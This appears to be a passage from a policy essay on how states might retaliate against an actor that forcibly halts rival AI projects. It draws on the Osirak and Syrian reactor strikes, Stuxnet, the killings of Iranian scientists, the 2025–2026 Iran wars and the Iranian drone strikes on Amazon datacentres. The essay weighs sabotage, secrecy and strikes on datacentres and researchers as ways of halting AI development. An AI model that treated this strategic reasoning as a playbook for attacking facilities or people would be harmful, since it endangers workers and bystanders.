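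**Casualties.** In the survey that Inkstick describes, support for harsher retaliation rose steadily with the severity of the attack, with no sharp threshold. This favours methods that damage only hardware, which Critch also prefers to explosives. Hendrycks and colleagues propose placing datacentres far from cities, which would spare bystanders but not the people inside. Kroenig thought American forces could attack Iran with few civilian deaths, and expected most of the dead to be soldiers, engineers, scientists and technicians. In a strike on an AI laboratory, most of the dead would be the project's researchers, and their surviving colleagues would be best able to restart the work.

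A hidden halt might provoke less retaliation for as long as it stays hidden. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a study in which 2,025 people chose between responses to imagined cyberattacks on the United States. In one scenario the intelligence services might be 70 per cent sure that China was responsible, and in another 40 per cent sure that it was Britain. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. But *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* cites research in which angry people who could not identify an attacker wanted to punish a similar group instead, so secrecy might only move the retaliation onto someone else. Secrecy also rules out most kinds of authority, because an actor cannot seek wide consent for an operation it means to deny.

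An agency that locks chips in a guarded warehouse can still return them, unlike an actor that has melted them. The owners of stored chips might get them back if they wait, and they risk losing them for good if they retaliate. But a halt that is easy to reverse also makes it easier for the projects to resume if the guards leave or the owners break in.

Compensation covers the part of G that comes from recovery, and it should work best on firms. It does less to address deterrence or injured pride, and a government might take an offer of money as an insult if the actor admitted no fault. Past settlements for seized property give some idea of when payment ends a dispute.

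A forecast with six conditions can be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards. If a state retaliated against a bloodless halt, a defender of the forecast could blame the halt's lack of authority. If the state did nothing, the defender could credit the lack of bloodshed. For the forecast to be useful, forecasters must specify in advance which conditions are important. On present evidence, casualties deserve the most weight because experiments have varied them directly, and certainty about the culprit comes next. The case for even-handedness and reversibility still rests mostly on reasoning.

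The third forecast also assumes that the halting actor can choose its method. An actor in a hurry may be unable to get consent or carry out a clean operation.

### Where the three forecasts disagree

| Point of disagreement | Strong and lasting retaliation | Limited retaliation | Retaliation that depends on the method | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main motive | Making the wrongdoer suffer | Deterring another halt or recovering a loss | Anger at how the actor carried out the halt | Whether attacks go on after the victim has rebuilt and faces no threat |
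| Effect of a handover that destroys the means of halting | Makes reprisals easier | Removes most of the reason for them | Small if the halt killed people or favoured one side | Whether reprisals rise or fall in the years after the attacker loses its power |
| Two halts with equal losses, one bloodless and authorised | Both lead to revenge | Both lead to little, if neither can recur | Far less revenge for the bloodless, authorised one | Different responses to attacks that did similar damage |
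| Offer of full compensation | Victims refuse it or go on punishing | Victims take it and stop | Victims take it if the halt was otherwise fair | Whether reprisals stop after payment |
| Likely targets | Anyone linked to the halting actor | Whoever could halt them again | Those who planned or carried out an abusive halt | Whether attackers pursue retired officials and uninvolved citizens |

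## Iraq and Syria after the bombing of their reactors

Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, before either could start operating. Neither country openly retaliated with military force in the years that followed. Iraq secretly started a much larger nuclear programme, while Syria apparently never rebuilt its reactor.

### The raid on Osirak

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France in the mid-1970s. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, and tried other ways to stop the project before bombing the reactor. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, recounts these attempts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. After diplomacy with France failed, explosions in April 1979 hit a French warehouse where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Bombings at the offices of French and Italian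 suppliers followed, and assassins killed three scientists working on the reactor, but Iraq continued the project.

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's reactor in less than two minutes. At least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died, according to *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021). Israel announced the raid the next day and called it self-defence. The deaths, the public humiliation and Israel's admission of responsibility gave Iraq a clear grievance.

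Iraq complained to the United Nations. On 19 June all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981). The Council called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to international inspectors, and considered Iraq "entitled to appropriate redress for the destruction it has suffered". It imposed no sanctions and created no body to assess the damage. In November the General Assembly noted with concern in *Resolution 36/27* that Israel had refused to comply.

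The United States could have imposed a real penalty, because it had supplied the aircraft on condition that Israel use them only in self-defence. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* uses declassified documents to show how quickly the United States softened its response. The Reagan administration suspended deliveries of further jets pending a legal review. About a week after the raid, the national security adviser told Reagan that the law did not require him to decide whether Israel had broken it. Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". Deliveries resumed that summer. In September 1982, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, voted to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegates walked out, and the United States did not fully return until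 the following February.

Israel escaped serious punishment largely because a superpower protected it. An actor that closed its allies' AI laboratories as well as its enemies' might find nobody willing to protect it.

Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, did not attack Israel. According to an American *Interagency Intelligence Assessment* (1981) from July, he instead suggested that other governments give the Arabs a nuclear deterrent to match Israel's. The raid also won Iraq sympathy in countries it had not harmed, because many delegates at an African summit in Nairobi had come to see the ruined reactor as a symbol of Third World aspirations.

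The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* says Israel suffered no real consequences for the bombing because Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980. Iraq's missiles could not reach Israel until Iraqi engineers extended their range later in the decade, so a reprisal had little chance of success. It would also have opened a second front while the war with Iran already threatened the regime. Iraq's inaction in 1981 is therefore poor evidence that Saddam did not want revenge. The official American investigation of Iraq's weapons, published in 2004 and quoted in the New Statesman, found that the bombing spurred him to build up his forces to confront Israel.

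### Jafar and the secret programme

When Israel attacked, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was in custody. Ramberg, writing for the Arms Control Association, says the regime arrested him in 1980 for complaining about a colleague's arrest. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, dates his imprisonment to 1979 and attributes it to suspected links with the opposition. In September 1981 Saddam brought him back to work on the nuclear programme, which Jafar eventually ran. Saddam complained to him that Israel could have nuclear weapons while Iraq could not, and said Iraq would need something to deter the Israelis in future. He told Jafar that the goal was now to build a bomb in secret.

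Saddam's stated motive was to prevent another attack. By Reiter's figures, the programme that followed grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These numbers are probably approximate, but an increase on anything like that scale is a major resumption.

Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Leaving would have looked like a confession. By staying, Iraq let IAEA inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins, which encouraged outsiders to think that its nuclear ambitions were over. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse their plants, hide the heat the plants gave off, and construct buildings whose walls would blow away in an explosion, leaving the frame standing for quick repair.

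The Iraqis tried several routes to a bomb. In 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, they began planning a secret reactor that would reuse pumps and heat exchangers from the wreck, but they had largely abandoned it by 1988. They put more effort into enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the rare isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. They used electromagnets and later centrifuges, with technology bought in West Germany. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected all 1,000 to be ready in 1993 or 1994, with enough material for one bomb.

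In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the American-led coalition that drove it out in 1991 also bombed its nuclear sites. The bombers missed significant parts of the programme that the coalition did not know about, and IAEA inspectors had to find and dismantle them. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor had therefore made the programme harder to halt a second time. A laboratory under an AI ban could use a wrecked datacentre as Iraq used Osirak, by inviting inspectors to photograph the ruins while its staff worked elsewhere.

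### Whether the raid bought time

Many Israelis and Americans regard the raid as a success because Iraq had no bomb when the coalition went to war with it in 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *‘81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* reported this view before the war, citing Israeli leaders, military specialists and scientists who were convinced that Osirak would by then have produced enough plutonium for weapons.

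Jeremy Tamsett made the argument more carefully, and Reiter treats his version as the best. Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which posed problems its scientists could not solve in time. The CIA's *Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) partly supports him. It estimated that Iraq could not produce bomb material before the 1990s without much more foreign help. But that estimate describes Iraq's prospects after the raid, and showing that the raid caused the delay also requires knowing what Iraq could have done with the reactor intact.

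Reiter thinks Osirak could have contributed very little to an Iraqi bomb. Estimates of how much plutonium it could produce in a year were about 1 kilogram (the CIA), 2 (the Iraqis), 4 (the French) and 8 (the Israelis). The most sophisticated type of bomb, which Iraq may not have been able to design, needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken two and a half years to produce on the Iraqi estimate. Operators would also have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times in front of French technicians, who filed daily reports. The work would have used more fuel than research did, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have cut it off. Iraq's scientists also hadn't worked out how to turn fissile material into a usable weapon by 1991, so Reiter doubts that they would have had a bomb by then in any case.

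He bases the Iraqi side on the accounts of four of the country's nuclear scientists, including Jafar, and on the testimony of Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who defected. He acknowledges that these sources disagree. Kamal called one of the four, Khidhir Hamza, a "professional liar", and another, Imad Khadduri, even claimed that Iraq had no weapons programme before the raid.

*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the Norwegian political scientist Braut-Hegghammer, comes close to Khadduri's position. She interviewed Jafar and some of his colleagues after the American invasion of 2003 and drew on other new Iraqi sources. She found that before the raid the programme had lacked consistent political direction and the organisation it needed. The attack had "mixed effects", because it led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme but forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. By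 1991, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

Both sides rely partly on witnesses with something to gain. Israeli leaders credited their own raid, and Iraqi scientists who spoke after 2003 had good reason to describe their bomb work as a response to aggression. Recordings of Saddam's private meetings, captured by American forces in 2003, are a useful check because he did not make them for foreigners. Brands and Palkki (2011) conclude from Iraqi records in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* that he wanted nuclear weapons mainly for offensive purposes. He hoped an Iraqi bomb would cancel out Israel's, so that he could fight a bloody conventional war against Israel. He was already telling aides in 1978 that Iraq needed such weapons.

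The raid therefore did not create his ambition, but it did prompt him to free Jafar and commit money and people to a secret effort. His programme expanded fast in the years after the raid, although in these records his talk of nuclear weapons runs only from 1978 to the raid. A column in Israel Hayom, an Israeli newspaper, suggests from this that Israel had discouraged him, but a ruler hiding a project has reason to talk about it less.

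The evidence that Saddam tried harder to get a bomb after the raid is strong, since it comes from several people who worked for him and fits what inspectors later found. It is less certain that he got closer to a bomb than he would have with Osirak intact, because that depends on how long the French and the inspectors would have kept control. Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict seems about right. Iraq's first concern after the raid was to resume its programme.

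### The missiles of 1991

Nearly ten years after the raid, Iraq did attack Israel. It fired about 40 missiles, starting in January 1991, the day after the coalition began bombing Iraq. Most fell on or near Tel Aviv and Haifa. In February several landed in the Negev desert, missing the nuclear reactor near Dimona that Iraq said it had aimed at. Israel is believed to have made the plutonium for its own weapons there. The attack looks like a delayed response to Osirak, and advocates of the pessimistic forecast could cite it as evidence that a victim may wait a decade for revenge.

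The timing suggests otherwise. Iraq's war with Iran ended in August 1988, and by then Iraq had missiles that could reach Israel, the same type it had fired at Tehran earlier that year. For more than two years it was able to strike Israel and had no other war to fight, yet it did not attack. In April 1990 Saddam threatened to burn half of Israel, but only if Israel attacked Iraq again. In January 1991 his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said publicly that Iraq would strike Israel if the coalition went to war.

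Iraq also had a strategic reason to fire missiles at Israel, which was not fighting it. If the missiles had provoked Israel into joining the war, Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia and other Arab members of the coalition would have found it very hard to keep fighting on Israel's side, and the coalition might have split. The United States took this risk seriously enough to press Israel not to respond, and Israel did not. By then Iraq also had less to lose by attacking, because it was already under heavy bombardment and an Israeli counterattack would have added relatively little.

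The attack on Dimona is harder to explain this way, since a missile on Tel Aviv was at least as likely to bring Israel into the war. The bombing of Osirak may well have influenced the choice of target. But coalition aircraft had bombed Iraq's remaining reactors only weeks before, and Iraq may have been answering that attack. Iraq probably chose when to fire at Israel for strategic reasons, and chose some of its targets partly because of a grievance over Osirak or the recent bombing. Saddam's later plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush, in 1993, was revenge for the Gulf War and had nothing to do with the reactor.

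The 1991 attack matters for the forecast of limited retaliation because a state that would never start a war over a past strike may still retaliate for it once a war has started for other reasons. An actor that halted rival AI projects would therefore have to worry about every later crisis in which one of the halted states had little left to lose.

Iraq's claim for compensation outlasted Saddam. In 2009 the government of Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki was still seeking payment from Israel for the reactor, citing Resolution 487. Israel has not paid. Maliki had spent decades in exile as an opponent of Saddam and had no personal reason to mourn the project, but the Iraqi state had inherited the claim, and pursuing it took little effort. The grievance had lasted 28 years, but it was mild, since the demand came without any threat of force.

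### Syria's reactor and the silence on both sides

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern Syrian desert near Deir el-Zour. This time Israel did not announce the raid, and its military censor kept Israeli journalists from reporting what they knew. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had violated its airspace, but President Bashar al-Assad said they had hit an unused military building. His government cleared the site and, for as long as it was in power, denied that a reactor had existed. Israel officially acknowledged the attack only in 2018, as the Greek news site Newsbeast reports in *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026).

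The IAEA confirmed in September 2026 that Syria had been building a nuclear reactor, after the government that replaced Assad let inspectors in. Its report, which the Associated Press describes in ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), found that the former authorities had failed to declare the reactor, a plant for making its fuel and a fuel store. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the reactor had been almost complete and lacked only its fuel. Syria lost years of work when the reactor was bombed, but there is no public evidence that it retaliated.

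Secrecy let Assad do nothing without appearing weak. If Israel had boasted of destroying a Syrian reactor, he would have had to choose between a war he was likely to lose and public humiliation. George W. Bush, then the American president, wrote in his memoirs that the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted silence to avoid backing Assad into a corner. Because Assad barely admitted that there had been a provocation, he avoided the disapproval that leaders risk when they denounce one and then do nothing. He also had his own reason for secrecy, since an undeclared reactor breached Syria's treaty obligations.

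American officials partly broke the silence in April 2008, when they showed Congress and the press photographs taken inside the reactor. They said they had waited in part because they feared Syria would retaliate. Assad kept denying everything and still did not strike. By then, retaliation would have been hard to reconcile with his claim that the reactor had never existed, so his denial may have restrained him more than Israel's silence did.

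The two cases cannot show how much secrecy mattered, though Olmert's reasoning remains plausible. Syria was much weaker than Israel, and that alone might have kept it from retaliating. Iraq did not retaliate militarily either, even though Israel had publicly announced the Osirak raid.

### Why a worldwide AI halt would be hard to hide

Israel and Syria could stay silent because few people knew about the reactor and both governments wanted to hide what had happened. A worldwide AI halt would involve many governments and companies, and most of them would have no reason to lie, because their projects would usually have been legal and often advertised. A listed company whose datacentres stopped working would have to explain itself to shareholders, insurers and customers within days. If one victim talked, the others would find it harder to pretend nothing had happened to them.

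Israel could destroy a single building and stay quiet. An actor that wants a lasting, worldwide halt to training powerful AI systems, however, must tell people what it forbids and what will happen if they disobey, because a secret prohibition would not deter anyone who had not yet been attacked.

The mutual silence that followed the Syrian bombing could still follow a narrower operation against an AI project. Suppose a government had signed a treaty against certain AI research and was breaking it in a hidden datacentre. If a rival quietly destroyed the building, the government could not complain of an attack without drawing attention to its own violation. Sabotage on the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder could have the same result. Silence becomes less likely the more ordinary and lawful the halted work is.

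### Rebuilding instead of revenge

Ramberg suggests that Syria stayed halted because it lacked the scientific capacity to rebuild. Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, offers a hypothesis that covers both countries. A state with very little nuclear technology may find rebuilding too expensive and give up, while one that has partly mastered it might either give up or try harder. Under this hypothesis, an attack is most likely to accelerate the programme of a state that already has the necessary skills, because it can rebuild quickly and its scientists and officials have careers invested in doing so. Syria had depended on North Korean help for its reactor, while Iraq had Jafar and several hundred colleagues. The leading AI states would be at the advanced end of this scale, since destroying their chips would leave thousands of trained researchers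 who know what to build next.

Syria's restraint was also less complete than it looked. In August 2026, IAEA inspectors visited a store that the new government had just disclosed and found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them made into fuel rods. Grossi says in *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear configurat să producă arme nucleare*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, that the inspectors had to knock down walls to reach it. Assad had apparently kept the fuel after his reactor was bombed. *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật* (2026), from the Vietnamese site Soha, reports that Israel bombed the entrances to a site believed to be this store when Assad's government fell in late 2024. It adds that Israeli officials still object to the new government's plan to keep the material for peaceful purposes.

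Seventeen years after the original raid, Israel still felt it had to enforce the halt. It could do so because it had kept the aircraft and the intelligence service that made the raid possible. The Iraqi programme likewise ended only after a second bombing campaign and years of intrusive inspection. An actor that halted rival AI projects and then completed a handover would have no such second chance unless its successors were willing to use force in its place.

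These cases are limited evidence about revenge because both victims faced an attacker that remained much stronger and could strike again. The danger of retaliating therefore never fell as it would after a handover. The victims may have preferred to rebuild, or revenge may have been too dangerous. Each raid also destroyed only one state-owned site and left the rest of the country's economy untouched. Jafar, the best-documented researcher, got out of custody and gained a far larger programme after the raid, so his career is a poor guide to what scientists would do if a halt took their work away for good.

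## Iran from Stuxnet to the war of 2026

Iran's nuclear programme has been attacked more often than any other, and by more methods. Since about 2009 its enemies have used malicious software, assassination, explosives, air strikes and finally open war. Iran has also retaliated far more often than Iraq or Syria did, so one can compare its responses to different kinds of attack. The comparison is imperfect because Iran was under sanctions for most of these years and was fighting Israel through allied militias, so it usually had more than one reason to retaliate.

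### Stuxnet and the cyberattacks of 2012

Iran's best-known uranium enrichment plant, at Natanz, uses centrifuges, which are tall cylinders that spin at very high speed. From about 2009, a computer worm that security researchers later named Stuxnet took over the equipment that controlled them. It made the centrifuges spin too fast and then too slowly until they broke, while showing the operators normal-looking recorded readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and outside experts think the worm caused most of these losses. The plant recovered within about a year.

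Iran did not respond at first because it did not know about the attack. Its engineers suspected bad parts or their own mistakes. A Belarusian security company found the worm in June 2010, and in November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that enemy software had caused trouble in some centrifuges. The New York Times reported in June 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm together. Neither government has officially confirmed this.

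Nobody has firmly tied an Iranian reprisal to Stuxnet, but two cyberattacks may have been reprisals. In the first, which began in December 2011, hackers flooded the websites of American banks with junk traffic so that customers could not reach their accounts. These denial-of-service attacks became almost weekly in September 2012 and continued into 2013. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians with attacking 46 companies, most of them banks, on behalf of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. In the second, on 15 August 2012, a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company, Saudi Aramco, and left a picture of a burning American flag. Aramco kept producing oil. American officials blamed Iran for both attacks, and Iran denied them.

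The group that claimed the bank attacks cited an anti-Muslim film, and the one that claimed Shamoon cited Saudi conduct in Syria and Bahrain. Neither motive concerned Iran's centrifuges. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, thought Iran had attacked the banks in response to sanctions. Those sanctions had shut Iranian banks out of much of the world's financial system that year, so American banks were a fitting target. Aramco was a fitting target too, because Europe stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012 and Saudi Arabia had offered to make up the shortfall.

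Shamoon also looks like a response to a different cyberattack. In April 2012 an unknown attacker wiped computers at Iran's oil ministry, and four months later Shamoon wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

The best evidence for a nuclear motive is an internal document of the US National Security Agency from April 2013, which Edward Snowden leaked. It says intercepted communications showed that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. It makes no such claim about Aramco, and instead mentions the attack on Iran's own oil industry. The bank attacks were therefore probably linked to the nuclear dispute, but the evidence for such a link is weak for Aramco. A link to Stuxnet in particular remains unproven for both, since "Western activities" could include sanctions as well as sabotage.

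If the bank attacks were retaliation for Stuxnet, Iran waited about eighteen months after the worm's discovery to respond. One likely reason is that it could not yet attack foreign networks on that scale in 2010. NSA analysts worried that Iran was learning from the attacks it had suffered. An actor that halts AI projects with malicious code runs the same risk, because the victims can keep the code and study it.

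### The scientists and the diplomats

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists, most of them with magnetic bombs attached to their cars or a bomb left near their homes. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived by getting out of his car before the bomb exploded. Ahmadinejad soon put him in charge of the country's atomic energy organisation, much as Saddam Hussein had promoted Jafar after the raid on Osirak. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. The United States denied involvement, and Israel has generally neither confirmed nor denied its own.

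On 13 February 2012, 33 days after the fourth killing, a motorcyclist in New Delhi stuck a magnetic bomb to an Israeli embassy car. The explosion wounded the wife of Israel's defence attaché. The same day, a driver at the Israeli embassy in Georgia found a bomb under his car, and police defused it. The next day, explosives went off by accident in a Bangkok house that a group of Iranians had rented. One of the Iranians lost his legs while trying to escape. Thai officials concluded that the group had meant to attack Israeli diplomats.

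The Delhi attack was probably connected to the killings of the scientists, because the attacker copied the method that had killed the fourth scientist a month before, a magnetic bomb attached from a motorcycle. But 12 February was also the anniversary of the 2008 car bombing that killed Imad Mughniyeh, a commander of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia allied with Iran. Hezbollah had promised to avenge him. Indian police also found that their main suspect had first visited Delhi in the spring of 2011, so the planning began before the last killing, though the date may have been chosen later. Iran denied any part in the attacks.

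None of the intended victims died. They had no known role in the assassinations, but the attackers could reach them more easily than the officials who had ordered the killings. This is the most worrying part of the episode for the engineers and diplomats of an actor that halts rival AI projects, because a state that cannot reach the decision-makers may instead attack whoever represents them abroad.

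### Enrichment as an answer

Iran responded differently in 2020 and 2021. On 27 November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist who had led Iran's earlier research on nuclear weapons. Iranian leaders promised revenge, but Iran's most important response was to enrich more uranium.

Four days after the killing, parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 per cent. The 2015 nuclear agreement had set a limit of 3.67 per cent, and Iran had already reached about 4.5 per cent after President Trump left the agreement. The law also told the government to end some IAEA inspections if foreign governments did not ease sanctions within two months. Iran began enriching to 20 per cent on 4 January 2021 and cut back the inspections in February.

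Fakhrizadeh's death certainly sped up the law, but members of parliament had already been working on the bill, whose title was about lifting sanctions. President Hassan Rouhani, who wanted to revive the agreement, opposed the bill. The killing seems to have helped the bill's supporters in an argument that Iranians were already having.

The link is clearer for the sabotage of Natanz. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the plant's power supply and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel. Two days later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, a level with hardly any civilian use, and it started within the week. Rouhani publicly called this an answer to the sabotage. Iranian diplomats were negotiating over the 2015 agreement in Vienna at the time, so Iran may also have wanted something to trade away.

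Neither step fits the definition of retaliation, because enriching uranium does no direct harm to anyone. They are closer to resumption, though Iran was expanding a programme that its enemies had interrupted for only a few weeks. A government can present such a step at home as a firm response. The step also undoes the saboteur's work and carries less risk than setting off a bomb in a foreign capital. After an AI halt, the equivalent would be for a state to respond to sabotage by training a larger model.

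### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and commanders on 13 June 2025. It also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, including Abbasi, who had survived an assassination attempt in 2010. The Iranian government counted about 1,000 dead in twelve days. Iran began firing missiles at Israel on the first evening and fired about 500 before the ceasefire. The missiles killed around 30 people, many of them in their homes.

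The United States joined in on 22 June, when American B-2 aircraft dropped 14 of their largest bombs on the nuclear sites, according to *President Trump Just Set a New Goal for the Iran War* (Carlin, 2026), which describes Iran's response as limited. The next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. It had warned Qatar first, and nobody was hurt. Iranian officials pointed out that they had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs. Trump thanked Iran for the warning, and a ceasefire followed within a day.

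Iran treated two attackers very differently within the same fortnight. Israel was still bombing and had killed hundreds of people, and Iran fought it for as long as the bombing lasted. The American raid lasted one night and killed few people, if any, and Iran chose a reply that let both sides stop. Iran also had far more to fear from an American escalation than from an Israeli one. We can't tell from this episode which of these differences mattered most, but it does show that a government at war with one attacker can still limit its response to another.

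Iran responded to the bombing by shutting out inspectors, and this lasted longer than its missile attacks. Parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the law took effect a week later. Lawmakers cited the attacks and accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext. In September 2025 Iran agreed with the agency on a way to bring inspectors back, but the United Nations then restored its old sanctions and the agency's board censured Iran again. These penalties helped keep the inspectors out, and Iran dropped the arrangement in November.

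### The war that began on 28 February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over its nuclear programme, and killed Khamenei. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz and firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states that hosted them.

This time Iran gave no warning. On 1 March an undetected drone killed six American reservists at a command post in Kuwait. An Army report on the attack, described in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), calls the first Iranian barrages the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. By 10 May the United Arab Emirates alone had shot down 551 ballistic missiles and more than 2,000 drones. At least 23 American service members had died by late November, according to Carlin.

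Only part of this can be counted as retaliation for attacks on a nuclear programme. The American and Israeli governments wanted to stop Iran from getting a bomb, but they also hoped to bring down its rulers. Weeks earlier, Iranian forces had killed thousands of protesters, and Trump had told the survivors that help was coming. He also spoke of taking Iran's oil. A government whose leader has just died in an air raid, and whose enemies are talking about overthrowing it, would fight back with everything it had even if it had never had a nuclear programme.

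The reasons for fighting have also multiplied. A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum to end the war in June, which broke down in July after Iran attacked ships in the strait. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that by early December, Trump said he no longer needed an agreement and would keep up the American naval blockade of Iran's ports. The speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, called the blockade harsher than fighting and replied that if Iran could not export oil through the Gulf, nobody else would. Nine months into the war, each side is mostly responding to what the other did the month before. If an actor that forcibly halted rival AI projects provoked such a war, its opponents might end up fighting over grievances that arose after it struck.

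Iran's reprisals against third parties have harmed it considerably. The Gulf states said they had taken no part in the attack, and the Security Council condemned Iran for striking them. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain later attacked Iran themselves. Iraq, by contrast, had won sympathy abroad in 1981 partly because it responded only with complaints.

### Amazon's datacentres in the Gulf

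The targets on 1 March included commercial datacentres. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that drones directly struck two datacentres in the Emirates run by Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and that a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage took systems offline at banks, payment firms and a taxi service. The Uptime Institute, which studies datacentre reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

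Amazon itself reported the damage, so it is not in dispute. Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) at first described the disruption as localised and limited, since Amazon spreads each region's servers over at least three separate zones and expects to lose one occasionally. But the drones had knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, and in April the Bahrain region failed completely. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover any data held only in Bahrain or only in a particular zone in the Emirates (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many with the help of backups.

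The Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it did computing for the American military. Iran did not claim to be attacking a rival's AI. Amazon would not comment on the Guards' explanation. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor cited by Tom's Hardware, said that classified military work runs only in facilities on American soil, though some contractors' data might have been in the Gulf. The explanation also fits poorly with Amazon's account that the Bahrain site was the only one the drones did not hit directly.

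A later claim is more relevant to nuclear reprisals. On 21 July the Guards announced that they had destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. They said they were responding to an American strike on the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither Amazon nor any American or Bahraini official confirmed the attack, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so the outage did not prove that missiles had hit it. The announcement is also poor evidence of a hit, but it is useful evidence of how Iran wanted people to understand its targets.

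In April the Guards also named Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta among their targets and told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces. Days later they threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI datacentre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and others are backing. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the wider complex by September, according to people quoted in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a news article posted on the forum Free Republic by the user BenLurkin. The delay may have other causes, but American firms now have to consider the risk of attack when they build in the region.

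These attacks harmed Amazon and the Emirati banks that rented its servers, though none of them had decided to bomb Iran. Retaliation for an AI halt could likewise hit companies that had no part in the decision. A company based in the halting actor's home country could own buildings within range of a halted state, and cheap drones are enough to wreck them. If the halting actor had begun by bombing datacentres, the halted state would find it easy to justify doing the same.

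### The missing uranium and the calls to leave the treaty

Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA is supposed to check such material every month, as the Russian-language outlet The Insider points out, but it has not seen the stockpile since the strikes. The agency's measure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope, uranium-235. The stockpile contained about 264 kilograms of that isotope, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched the material a little further and lost none of it.

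In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA told its members that Iran would not even discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening to attack again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) adds that Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep secret what it learned. Inspectors have not entered any of the bombed sites. For months the only plant open to them has been the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. They visited it in September.

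Inspectors have never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, the day the agency's board found the country in breach of its obligations. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that the attackers bombed. If it survived, it would be the obvious place for Iran to finish enriching uranium to weapons grade, because the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the country's other enrichment plants.

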